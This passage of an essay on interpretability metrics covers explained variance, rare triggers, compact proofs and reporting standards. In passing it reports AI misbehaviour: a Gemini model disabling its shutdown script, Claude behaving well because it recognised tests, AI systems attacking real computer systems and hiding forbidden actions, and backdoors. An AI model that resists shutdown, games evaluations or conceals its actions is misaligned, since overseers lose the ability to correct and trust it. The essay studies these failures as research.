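Yet the jump could be the model's only dangerous behavior. On just the inputs with jumps, the approximation has a squared residual of 100 against a variance of 1, so its explained share is −9,900%.

The test data may not contain any jumps. If one input in 10,000 causes a jump, a random sample of 1,000 inputs has a 90% chance of containing none, and the measured share would then be 100%. A sample would need about 30,000 inputs to have a 95% chance of including at least one. In a service that handles a million requests a day, there would be about 100 jumps a day, and a person who knew the trigger could cause one at will.

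People build models like this on purpose to study backdoors, behaviors that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. Something similar can happen by accident. Shone and Dunlap examined models trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, so a low score on a test of that knowledge does not show that it is gone. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that companies keep AI out of many high-stakes settings because a few mistakes could be very harmful and nobody can fully set limits on a model's behavior. He hopes interpretability will help bound the range of possible errors, which an average cannot do.

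### Familiar text and unusual prompts

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, by the pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026), raises an objection of this kind to Goodfire's results on neurons. Elhage and colleagues wanted to reverse-engineer transformers partly because people keep discovering unexpected and sometimes harmful behaviors in models, even years after training. An explanation is therefore most valuable for inputs unlike those people have already studied. Neurons may look simple on familiar text but much less simple on the prompts that made people want interpretability, so the choice of dataset partly determines how hard the problem seems.

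The post lists kinds of text on which researchers should repeat such tests:

- patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, such as observations from a randomly generated process
- random words strung together
- "glitch" tokens and phrases that set off strange behavior
- system prompts and other documents that developers emphasize in training
- jailbreaks and malicious requests

It also suggests a simple baseline, which is whether an explanation predicts the model's behavior better than just reading the prompt does.

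These are proposals, and testingthewaters reports no results. Two findings on other methods suggest the worry is reasonable. Anthropic's attribution graph for a disguised malicious request consisted mostly of error nodes at the disguised words, and when Google DeepMind's probes used SAE reconstructions, they lost far more performance on unfamiliar harmful prompts than on familiar ones. Neurons have no reconstruction error, but on rare inputs their descriptions can still fail, and the finding that a model needs only a few neurons at a time may not hold. An overall average would hardly reveal these failures. If descriptions were 95% accurate on ordinary passages and no better than guessing on jailbreaks, and one passage in 1,000 was a jailbreak, the average accuracy would still round to 95%.

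### Proofs that cover every input

Proving something about all inputs at once avoids depending on a sample. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this for 151 small transformers that read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model had one single-head attention layer and no MLP. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

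The simplest proof runs the model on every input. This gives the exact accuracy, but the number of inputs grows exponentially with their length, so the method is infeasible for larger models. A shorter proof has to treat many inputs together, which requires knowing something about how the model works. The researchers found that each model gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next lower one, and then copies the numbers it attends to. If the largest number is 5 above the other three, it gets more than 99% of the attention.

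This understanding shortens the proof in two steps:

1. The order of the numbers barely matters, and attention takes a weighted average. Gross and colleagues show that if a model is right on certain simpler inputs, it must also be right on the original one. The simpler inputs contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The proof therefore has to check combinations of three numbers instead of four.
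2. Attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to. The proof can therefore group all the sufficiently small numbers together and assume that the worst of them is present, which leaves combinations of two.

When a proof about a model's accuracy leaves out a calculation, it has to assume the worst possible result for that calculation. Gross and colleagues call this "pessimal ablation". A faithfulness test might replace the unexplained parts of a model with their means, but pessimal ablation replaces them with the values that reduce accuracy the most. The proof therefore gives a lower bound on the model's accuracy.

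| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion | 1 billion |
| Combinations of three numbers | 95.3% | 34 million | 16,000 |
| Combinations of two numbers | 70.2% | 2 million | 8,000 |
| The same, without the "mean+diff" trick | 34.9% | 2 million | 8,000 |

The last column estimates how many numbers someone would still have to measure to describe the model's behavior fully, if the proof's assumptions about the model's structure are right. Across the 102 kinds of proof the researchers tried, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer numbers to measure but gave weaker guarantees.

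The mean+diff trick uses a small piece of understanding to tighten a bound. Take the sum of two terms, 10y and −10y + z, where y is 0 or 1 and z is −1 or 1. The sum equals z, so it is never below −1. Minimizing each term separately gives 0 and −11, which guarantees only that the sum is at least −11. This bound is too low because it uses y = 0 in the first term and y = 1 in the second. If we know that the second term depends mostly on y, we can move its average for each y, which is −10y, into the first term. The first term becomes 0, the second becomes z, and the bound becomes exactly −1.

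More accurate explanations also gave better guarantees for proofs of the same length. Some proofs approximate all the attention scores with a single pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention. The guaranteed accuracy tended to be higher for models where this pattern was more dominant. For one type of proof, the pattern's dominance explained 41% of the variation in guaranteed accuracy between models.

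### How unexplained noise loosens the bound

The main obstacle for Gross and colleagues was noise, meaning small parts of the calculation with no structure that they could describe. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices. Approximating the final product by one pattern causes little error, but computing that product exactly takes a lot of computation. When they approximated each matrix separately, the error they had to allow for was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless.

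With 100 independent errors of +0.01 or −0.01, the total is typically around 0.1, because most of them cancel. Unless a proof shows why they cancel, it can only guarantee that the total is at most 1. The gap widens with more errors, and large models have many more layers in which errors can combine. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why noise stays small, in which case better interpretability would not solve the problem.

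Even the good bounds are too loose for rare events. A guarantee of 95.3% allows errors on nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, while the average model makes about 13,000. Ruling out a failure on one input in 10,000 would take a guarantee above 99.99%. The bound's advantage over a test is that it counts every input, however rare, but it is still an average over a chosen distribution, in this case one where every input is equally likely. Nobody has a mathematical description of everything people might type into a chatbot, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) says its own approach still needs a way to handle such real-world distributions.

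*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a general way to grade explanations, regardless of how researchers found them. The bound's tightness measures an explanation's accuracy, and the proof's length measures its simplicity. This method would avoid many of the arbitrary choices in faithfulness scores, but it is useful only if explanations of realistic models can score above zero.

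### Estimates without guarantees

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with estimates of what typically happens. ARC, which funded their project, pursues this idea by trying to calculate a model's accuracy from its weights, without running it on examples. It compares the result with an estimate from random samples that uses the same amount of computation. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of models released in January 2026, shows how far this work has progressed. The models have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, and one family finds the position of the second-largest number in a list.

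| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | ARC's understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | Almost 100% | Full |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less full |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial |

The smallest of these three models shows why the method would be valuable for rare failures. Its output depends on a weighted difference between the two numbers, and for some inputs the two weights are equal to within about 1 part in 2,000. From this, ARC calculated that the model should make about one error in 13,000 inputs, which is very close to the measured rate. Estimating that rate by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of inputs.

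The method failed on the model with 432 parameters. ARC worked out what five of its 16 hidden neurons do. For example, one tracks roughly the largest number up to the previous step, and others track the largest with certain recent numbers left out. The researchers used this idea to build a model by hand that is 99% accurate, but they could not match most of the trained neurons to its parts, and the approximation errors grew as the neurons became more complex. They would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate the trained model's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, a talk from August, Hilton (2026) still presented this as a target that can be surprisingly hard to reach.

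ARC's standard is much stricter than the usual ones. Many researchers would accept five neurons with clear functions and a working copy of the algorithm as a successful explanation, even though those results don't show how often the model fails, which someone worried about rare errors needs to know.

### The case for complete explanations

Researchers disagree about whether a nearly complete explanation is a sensible goal. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a late 2025 essay by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, gives two main reasons to pursue it. The first is that some explanations for a model's behavior are hard to tell apart from the outside. For example, a model might behave well because it is trustworthy or because it is scheming. The essay compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which can mislead a programmer in ways that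 a proper debugger would immediately correct. The second reason is that future AI may differ greatly from current models, and people who know why a safety method works have a better chance of predicting when it will stop working.

The essay also argues that progress is measurable. Every method currently scores zero on the strictest tests, such as replacing a model's activations with ones simulated from their explanations, so researchers can advance by passing gradually stricter tests. As an example of progress, the essay cites circuits with only about half a dozen neurons and attention channels. The IOI circuit, for a behavior of similar complexity, has over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each. However, the smaller circuits come from models trained from scratch to have few connections, so they don't explain existing models.

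A commenter on the essay objects that models absorb much of the world's detail, more than any person can hold in mind. Answering even one question with certainty would be nearly as hard, because a researcher would have to show that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates the answer. The jump on one input in 10,000 is this kind of structure. The commenter adds that if the goal is only a more reliable answer, it is unclear how the ambitious approach differs from the practical one.

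To get around human limits, ARC plans to have algorithms find and use the explanations. It calls this approach ambitious and mechanistic but perhaps not interpretability, since people may never read the explanations. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), its returning executive director calls the plan to detect misalignment this way "an ambitious bet", and the results from the 432-parameter model suggest that it is unlikely to succeed.

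### The case for partial explanations

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal in 2025. Its *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published that December, calls the goal "far out of reach". Models now act over many steps and use tools, which makes their behavior more complex. They can compensate when researchers remove one of their parts, which muddles experimental results. The approximation error of learned dictionaries also shows no sign of disappearing.

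The team's deeper complaint is that approximation error is hard to interpret. The team spent much of 2024 reducing the reconstruction error of SAEs, but could not say what a lower error meant or how low it had to be. It learned more by testing SAEs on tasks, and now thinks researchers should judge even ambitious work by performance on tasks instead of by approximation error.

Its main example comes from Anthropic. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behavior had fallen to 0%, largely because the model recognized that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had calculated the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts and understood very little else about the model's internals. SAEs did no better than this simple method. The experiment was very useful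 because it proved that 0% was wrong, but it removed only part of the model's awareness of testing, so 8% may not be the true rate either.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also describes an investigation that did not need the model's internals. The researchers wanted to know why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether to finish its task first. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

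Critics think this approach gives up too much. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 forum post, argues that if researchers always compare interpretability with simpler methods that ignore the model's internals, they will continue only the work that performs better on the task, whether or not it produces understanding. Google DeepMind's team agrees that some researchers should keep pursuing basic science, and presents complete reverse-engineering as one of several approaches that might succeed.

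Anthropic's team moved in the same direction a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim to understand models' mechanisms fully, but now focuses more on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is the need to find out why Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Another is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so monitors that read only text may miss more. The urgency of these problems is a good reason for a company to change its priorities, but it does not show that a partial explanation could rule out rare failures.

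### One reliable finding

Peng and colleagues defend SAEs on different grounds, distinguishing between acting on a known concept and discovering an unknown one. The best-known negative results come from acting on known concepts. In one set of 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers that used SAE latents did no better than those that used the original activations.

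But a classifier needs someone to name the concept first. An SAE can list thousands of candidates, and researchers can search the list for those that predict, say, which news headlines people click on. They may find an ordinary concept, such as surprise, that nobody had thought to test. They can then test it directly on the headlines without the SAE, so it doesn't matter whether the SAE explained 60% or 90% of the variance. Google DeepMind's team also considers SAEs powerful tools for discovery, though it was disappointed with them in other uses.

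How complete an explanation has to be therefore depends on its use:

| Use | What the explanation has to capture |
|---|---|
| Suggesting a hypothesis about data | One concept that later tests confirm |
| Showing that a model has a hidden goal | One finding that an experiment confirms |
| Explaining a single loan decision | Whatever affected that decision |
| Detecting a known kind of harmful request | Nearly all requests of that kind, including unfamiliar ones |
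| Replacing a model with its approximation | Nearly all of the model's behavior on the inputs it will receive |
| Showing that a model has no dangerous behavior | Every input that could cause one |

An audit can fall into the second row or the last, depending on its result. Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden dangerous behavior, and that a search finds it 60% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the search finds something, the model has such a behavior. If it finds nothing, the chance that the model has one falls only from 10% to 4.3%. A search that succeeded 99% of the time would lower it to 0.1%. For behaviors that nobody has seen before, auditors don't know how often their search would succeed.

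## How to report explained and unexplained behavior

Because different uses need different degrees of completeness, readers can judge an explained share only if they know what the researchers measured and how. Seven items supply most of that information:

| Item | What to report | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity explained | Activations at a named layer, an output, a loss or a decision | A reconstruction can explain 99% of activation variance and still lose everything the later layers need |
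| Reference distribution | The source and number of inputs, and any that the researchers left out | The same function can be 18% additive in one population and 95% in another |
| Formula | The exact calculation, including the order of averaging | Two formulas called FVU can give explained shares of 94.6% and 72.5% for the same reconstructions |
| Baseline | What counts as zero, and how well simpler methods score | The same spliced loss can count as 90% or 97% recovered |
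| Complexity | Dictionary size and L0, or the number of nodes and connections | A copy of the model would explain 100% |
| Spread across inputs | Results for each kind of input, and the worst cases | An average of 99% can hide a complete failure on one input in 10,000 |
| Residual | Its size, how predictable it is and its effect on the model | It may be noise, unlearned features or the behavior that matters most |

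The wording of a claim should match what the method can establish. An explained share by itself supports saying that an approximation "predicts" the model's behavior, but saying that the model "uses" the mechanism it describes requires an intervention. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) compares 186 claims in 50 papers with what their methods could establish. In one common mismatch, researchers changed an activation, saw the output change, and wrote that the component "encodes" something or that they had found "the" circuit. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, audited ten papers and found none with a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims.

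A report of scores for written descriptions also needs to state how the scores were produced and how stable they are. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the text, the random draw of example passages, the model that writes the descriptions, and the phrasing of the descriptions. For Pythia-160M, the draw accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores, while the kind of SAE accounted for less than 7%. Average scores looked fairly stable, but the ten best latents on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance. They therefore ask researchers to report the text, how examples were chosen, the number of draws, the describing model and at least one measure of stability. They tested only one layer in each of two models.

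### Explanations as estimates

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. With 10,000 independent tests and a 5% false-positive rate, about 500 would look significant by chance.

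*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability produces similar false discoveries. Its first demonstration runs BERT, an older language model, with random weights on 300 sentences from film reviews. Some activation patterns still correlated "significantly" with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on the activations predicted this better than chance.

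A correction for multiple tests would remove the correlations, but the classifier's success is harder to dismiss. In a larger experiment, the researchers trained classifiers on each layer of the real BERT and of 100 random copies. The classifiers for every layer of the real model did much better than guessing, but their results were not statistically distinguishable from those for the random copies. Even a random network passes on some information about which words are in the text, and those words reveal much of the sentiment.

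Other findings still held after comparison with the random copies, though they looked smaller. BERT's middle layers predicted parts of speech better than the random copies did. In Pythia-160M, the researchers kept the trained word vectors, randomized the later layers and predicted the coordinates of places from their names. R² was about 0.45 with the word vectors alone and about 0.38 after the random layers. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones, so training had added something beyond the word vectors.

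The test behind these comparisons is simple:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) ÷ (1 + number of random networks)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Some controls, such as rotating the model's activations at random, take only one extra run of the model. Using 20 random networks as a control for an SAE takes more compute, because it requires training 20 more SAEs.

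Suppose an SAE explains 85% of the variance in a trained model's activations and also 85% in copies of the model with randomized weights. The result for the trained model is still a correct measurement, but it is not evidence that training organized the model's activations into sparse features.

The broader proposal treats every explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions the explanation should answer, what form it may take and how they measure its errors. They would report the lowest error that any explanation of that form can reach, which the paper calls the residual risk. If the approximation is additive and the function's inputs are independent, functional ANOVA gives this error as the variance of the interactions. Researchers would also give the uncertainty, compare the result with controls, and report every explanation that fits equally well.

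The paper's experiments cover only classifiers trained on two small models, so they show that the problem exists but not how often it has misled researchers.

### An interval for an explained share

A measured share would change if the researchers had tested other prompts. They can estimate by how much with a bootstrap, which reuses the data they already have:

1. For each test document, record the sum of the squared residuals and the sum of the squared distances from the mean.
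2. Draw documents at random, with replacement, until the new sample has as many as the original.
3. Add up the two sums over the new sample and calculate the explained share.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results form a 95% interval.

Strictly, each new sample needs its own mean, but in a large sample the mean hardly changes.

We should sample whole documents rather than individual tokens, because tokens in the same document resemble each other. Suppose each document has 500 tokens, and the errors on any two tokens in the same document have a correlation of 0.05. The uncertainty of the average error is then about five times (the square root of 1 + 499 × 0.05) what we would get by treating the tokens as independent.

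An interval reflects only the choices that vary in the resampling. Delisle and Tan measured how much their method of setting aside very large activations improved the scores of an SAE's top latents, and resampled the latents 2,000 times. For GPT-2, the improvement was 0.257 (interval 0.196–0.313) when a Qwen model wrote the descriptions and 0.049 (interval 0.008–0.092) when a Mistral model did. The intervals don't overlap because the resampling didn't vary the model that wrote the descriptions. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) handles this well by stating that its intervals hold the selected attention heads fixed and reporting variation between seeds separately.

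To test whether the explanation itself would change, researchers have to repeat the whole search on each new sample. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, did this 100 times with bootstrap samples for circuits in three language models. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number of distinct connections in both. The average was 0.56, so two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72. With freshly generated prompts, the overlap was 0.79, so the bootstrap may exaggerate the instability. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap under the bootstrap is above 0.8.

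Researchers who use an SAE also need to retrain it with new seeds. Suppose five SAEs explain 84.6%, 85.1%, 85.0%, 84.4% and 85.4% of the variance. The mean is 84.9% and the standard deviation is 0.4 points. If results vary roughly normally between seeds, the 95% interval for the long-run average is 84.4–85.4%. The 95% interval for one more SAE is wider, 83.7–86.1%, because a single run varies more than an average.

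Reporting the best result from a search also tends to overstate faithfulness. Suppose 20 circuits all have a true faithfulness of 80%, and each measurement has a standard error of 3 points. The highest of the 20 measurements will be about 86% on average. The simplest remedy is to choose the circuit on one set of prompts and measure it on another. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) instead proposes intervals that remain valid while researchers keep testing and refining candidates.

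None of these intervals accounts for failures missing from the test data, such as a backdoor that no prompt in the sample triggers.

### Parts that can replace each other

The total share should come first, since it doesn't depend on how the credit is divided. Two figures for each part then show how much the parts overlap:

share alone = explained share of the best approximation that uses only this part

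share added last = total explained share − explained share of the best approximation without this part

In the earlier example of two correlated inputs, each explained 90% alone and 10% when added last, so either can replace most of the other. An input can also explain more when added last than alone. If the output is the XOR of two independent, evenly split inputs, each explains 0% alone and 100% when added last, because predicting the output requires both.

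"Best" means researchers refit the approximation for each calculation. If they delete a part without refitting the rest, the remaining parts can't compensate, and the deleted part looks more necessary than it is. For an SAE with tens of thousands of latents, the parts would have to be groups of latents.

Researchers can also report how often each part recurs. With several seeds, this is the share of runs that contain a matching latent. *CIRCUS* (2026) applies a similar idea to attribution graphs. It prunes one graph with many thresholds, scores each connection by how often it survives, and sorts the connections into core, contingent and noise. This takes little compute because it traces the model only once, but for the same reason it doesn't show whether a connection would recur on another prompt or with another transcoder.

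Sometimes the right result to report is a list of alternatives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a model that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two components, A and B, and outputs A OR B. With the rest of the model set to 0, a circuit containing only A, only B or both reproduces every output. A researcher with only this evidence should report that either component is enough. A further test can narrow the list. If we set A to 1 when the input is 0, the model outputs 1, but the circuit with only B outputs 0. The same test on B rules out the circuit with only A.

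### Model class reliance

Seeds give only a few of the explanations that fit well. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define the range of a variable's importance over all of them. They start with a single model:

model reliance = loss when the variable's values are scrambled between cases ÷ ordinary loss

A reliance of 1 means that the model doesn't rely on the variable, and 2 means that scrambling the variable doubles the loss. A Rashomon set contains every model of a chosen kind whose loss is at most a set amount above that of a reference model. Model class reliance is the lowest and highest reliance within the set. If the lowest is well above 1, every model in the set relies on the variable, and if the highest is close to 1, none relies on it much.

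Suppose x1 and x2 are always equal and have variance 1, and the outcome is x1 plus noise with variance 1. All models of the form w × x1 + (1 − w) × x2 predict equally well. Scrambling x1 raises the squared error from 1 to 1 + 2w², so for weights between 0 and 1 the reliance on x1 ranges from 1 to 3. A researcher who fitted one model could report any value in that range.

Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a risk score used in courts, with data on 3,373 defendants in Florida. COMPAS is proprietary, so they studied flexible models that predict its violent-recidivism score. They included models whose loss was up to about 10% above the reference model's.

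| Variables | Reliance of the reference model | Range over all good models | 95% bootstrap interval for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00–1.56 | 1.00–1.73 |
| Age, prior offenses and felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77–3.61 | 1.62–3.96 |

The reference model hardly relies on race and sex, but the range shows that another model could fit almost as well and have its loss rise by 56% when those two variables are scrambled. Every good model relies on age, prior offenses and the type of charge. Applying these results to COMPAS requires assuming that at least one of the good models relies on these variables as much as COMPAS does.

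*The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) objects that a range doesn't show which values are more plausible. The range can also be hard to compute. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) lists every good tree and calculates the limits directly, while *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) finds the limits by optimization. Fisher and colleagues left computing the range for neural networks as an open problem. For SAEs, researchers can report the range over their seeds, but the full range may be much wider.

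### An example report

A paper might summarize an SAE study in one sentence: "Our SAE explains 85% of the variance in the model's activations." The table gives a fuller report of the same study. **The study and all its numbers are invented.**

| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Quantity explained | Residual stream after layer 14 of a 28-layer language model (2,560 dimensions) |
| Reference distribution | 2,000 web documents of 512 tokens, none used in training; first token of each left out |
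| Formula | 1 − total squared residual ÷ total squared distance from the mean |
| Explained share | 84.9%, averaged over five seeds |
| Uncertainty | 84.5–85.3% from resampling documents; 84.4–85.4% across the five seeds |
| Complexity | 65,536 latents, 64 active per token |
| Simpler methods | 61% for 64 principal components; 58% for an SAE with random, frozen directions |
| Random networks | 68–74% for SAEs trained on 20 random copies of the model (p = 0.048) |
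| Effect on predictions | Loss of 2.60 intact, 2.78 with the reconstruction and 6.20 with the mean activation (95% of loss recovered); same top token in 83% of cases |
| Spread across inputs | 72% on code and 64% on jailbreaks; below 74% on the worst 5% of web documents |
| Residual | 15.1% of the variance: 5.7 points linearly predictable from the activation and 9.4 points not |
| Latents found with all five seeds | 47% of latents; 76.0% of the variance alone, 46.9% when added last |
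| Other latents | 53% of latents; 38.0% of the variance alone, 8.9% when added last |
| Written descriptions | 35% of the activation variance, with every latent's strength predicted from its description |
| Limits | No test of whether the model uses these latents separately; no search for rare triggers |

The single sentence is accurate, but different readers would draw different conclusions from the full report. Someone planning to monitor jailbreaks would see that the SAE misses over a third of the variance on them. Someone who wants to read the descriptions would learn that they predict only 35%. A researcher interested in superposition would compare the 85% with the 68–74% for random networks and see that much of the score doesn't depend on training.

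### Objections to standard reports

A table of 15 rows can bury the main result. Interviews by Xuan and colleagues also showed that more information doesn't guarantee better understanding. In their later study, stating an explanation's limits did help. This supports putting the most important limit next to the main result, although the participants were not interpretability researchers. For the invented study, the summary could read "With 64 latents per token, our SAE explains 85% of activation variance on web text but only 64% on jailbreaks." The table can then go in an appendix.

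Standard measures also encourage researchers to optimize for them. SAEs trained for good reconstruction with few latents can learn to leave out general concepts, and transcoders trained together for low loss can learn to compensate for each other's errors. A stability threshold has a similar weakness, because two circuits that each contain a random 90% of a model's connections have an expected overlap of about 0.82, which would pass the suggested bar of 0.8. Reporting complexity and the overlap expected by chance would expose this case. Comparing results with those from partly random SAEs, as Korznikov and colleagues recommend, would help show whether a high score came mostly from the method's flexibility. Using several measures makes gaming harder, but nobody has shown that it prevents gaming. Tests that the researchers did not use during development are a further safeguard.

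Some useful findings don't need an overall percentage of behavior explained, such as evidence that a model recognizes tests or a latent that suggests a hypothesis. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work and studies of what people understand from its framework. But researchers who claim to have confirmed a hypothesis should report the size of the effect, its uncertainty, a control such as changing a random direction by the same amount, and how many other hypotheses they tried.
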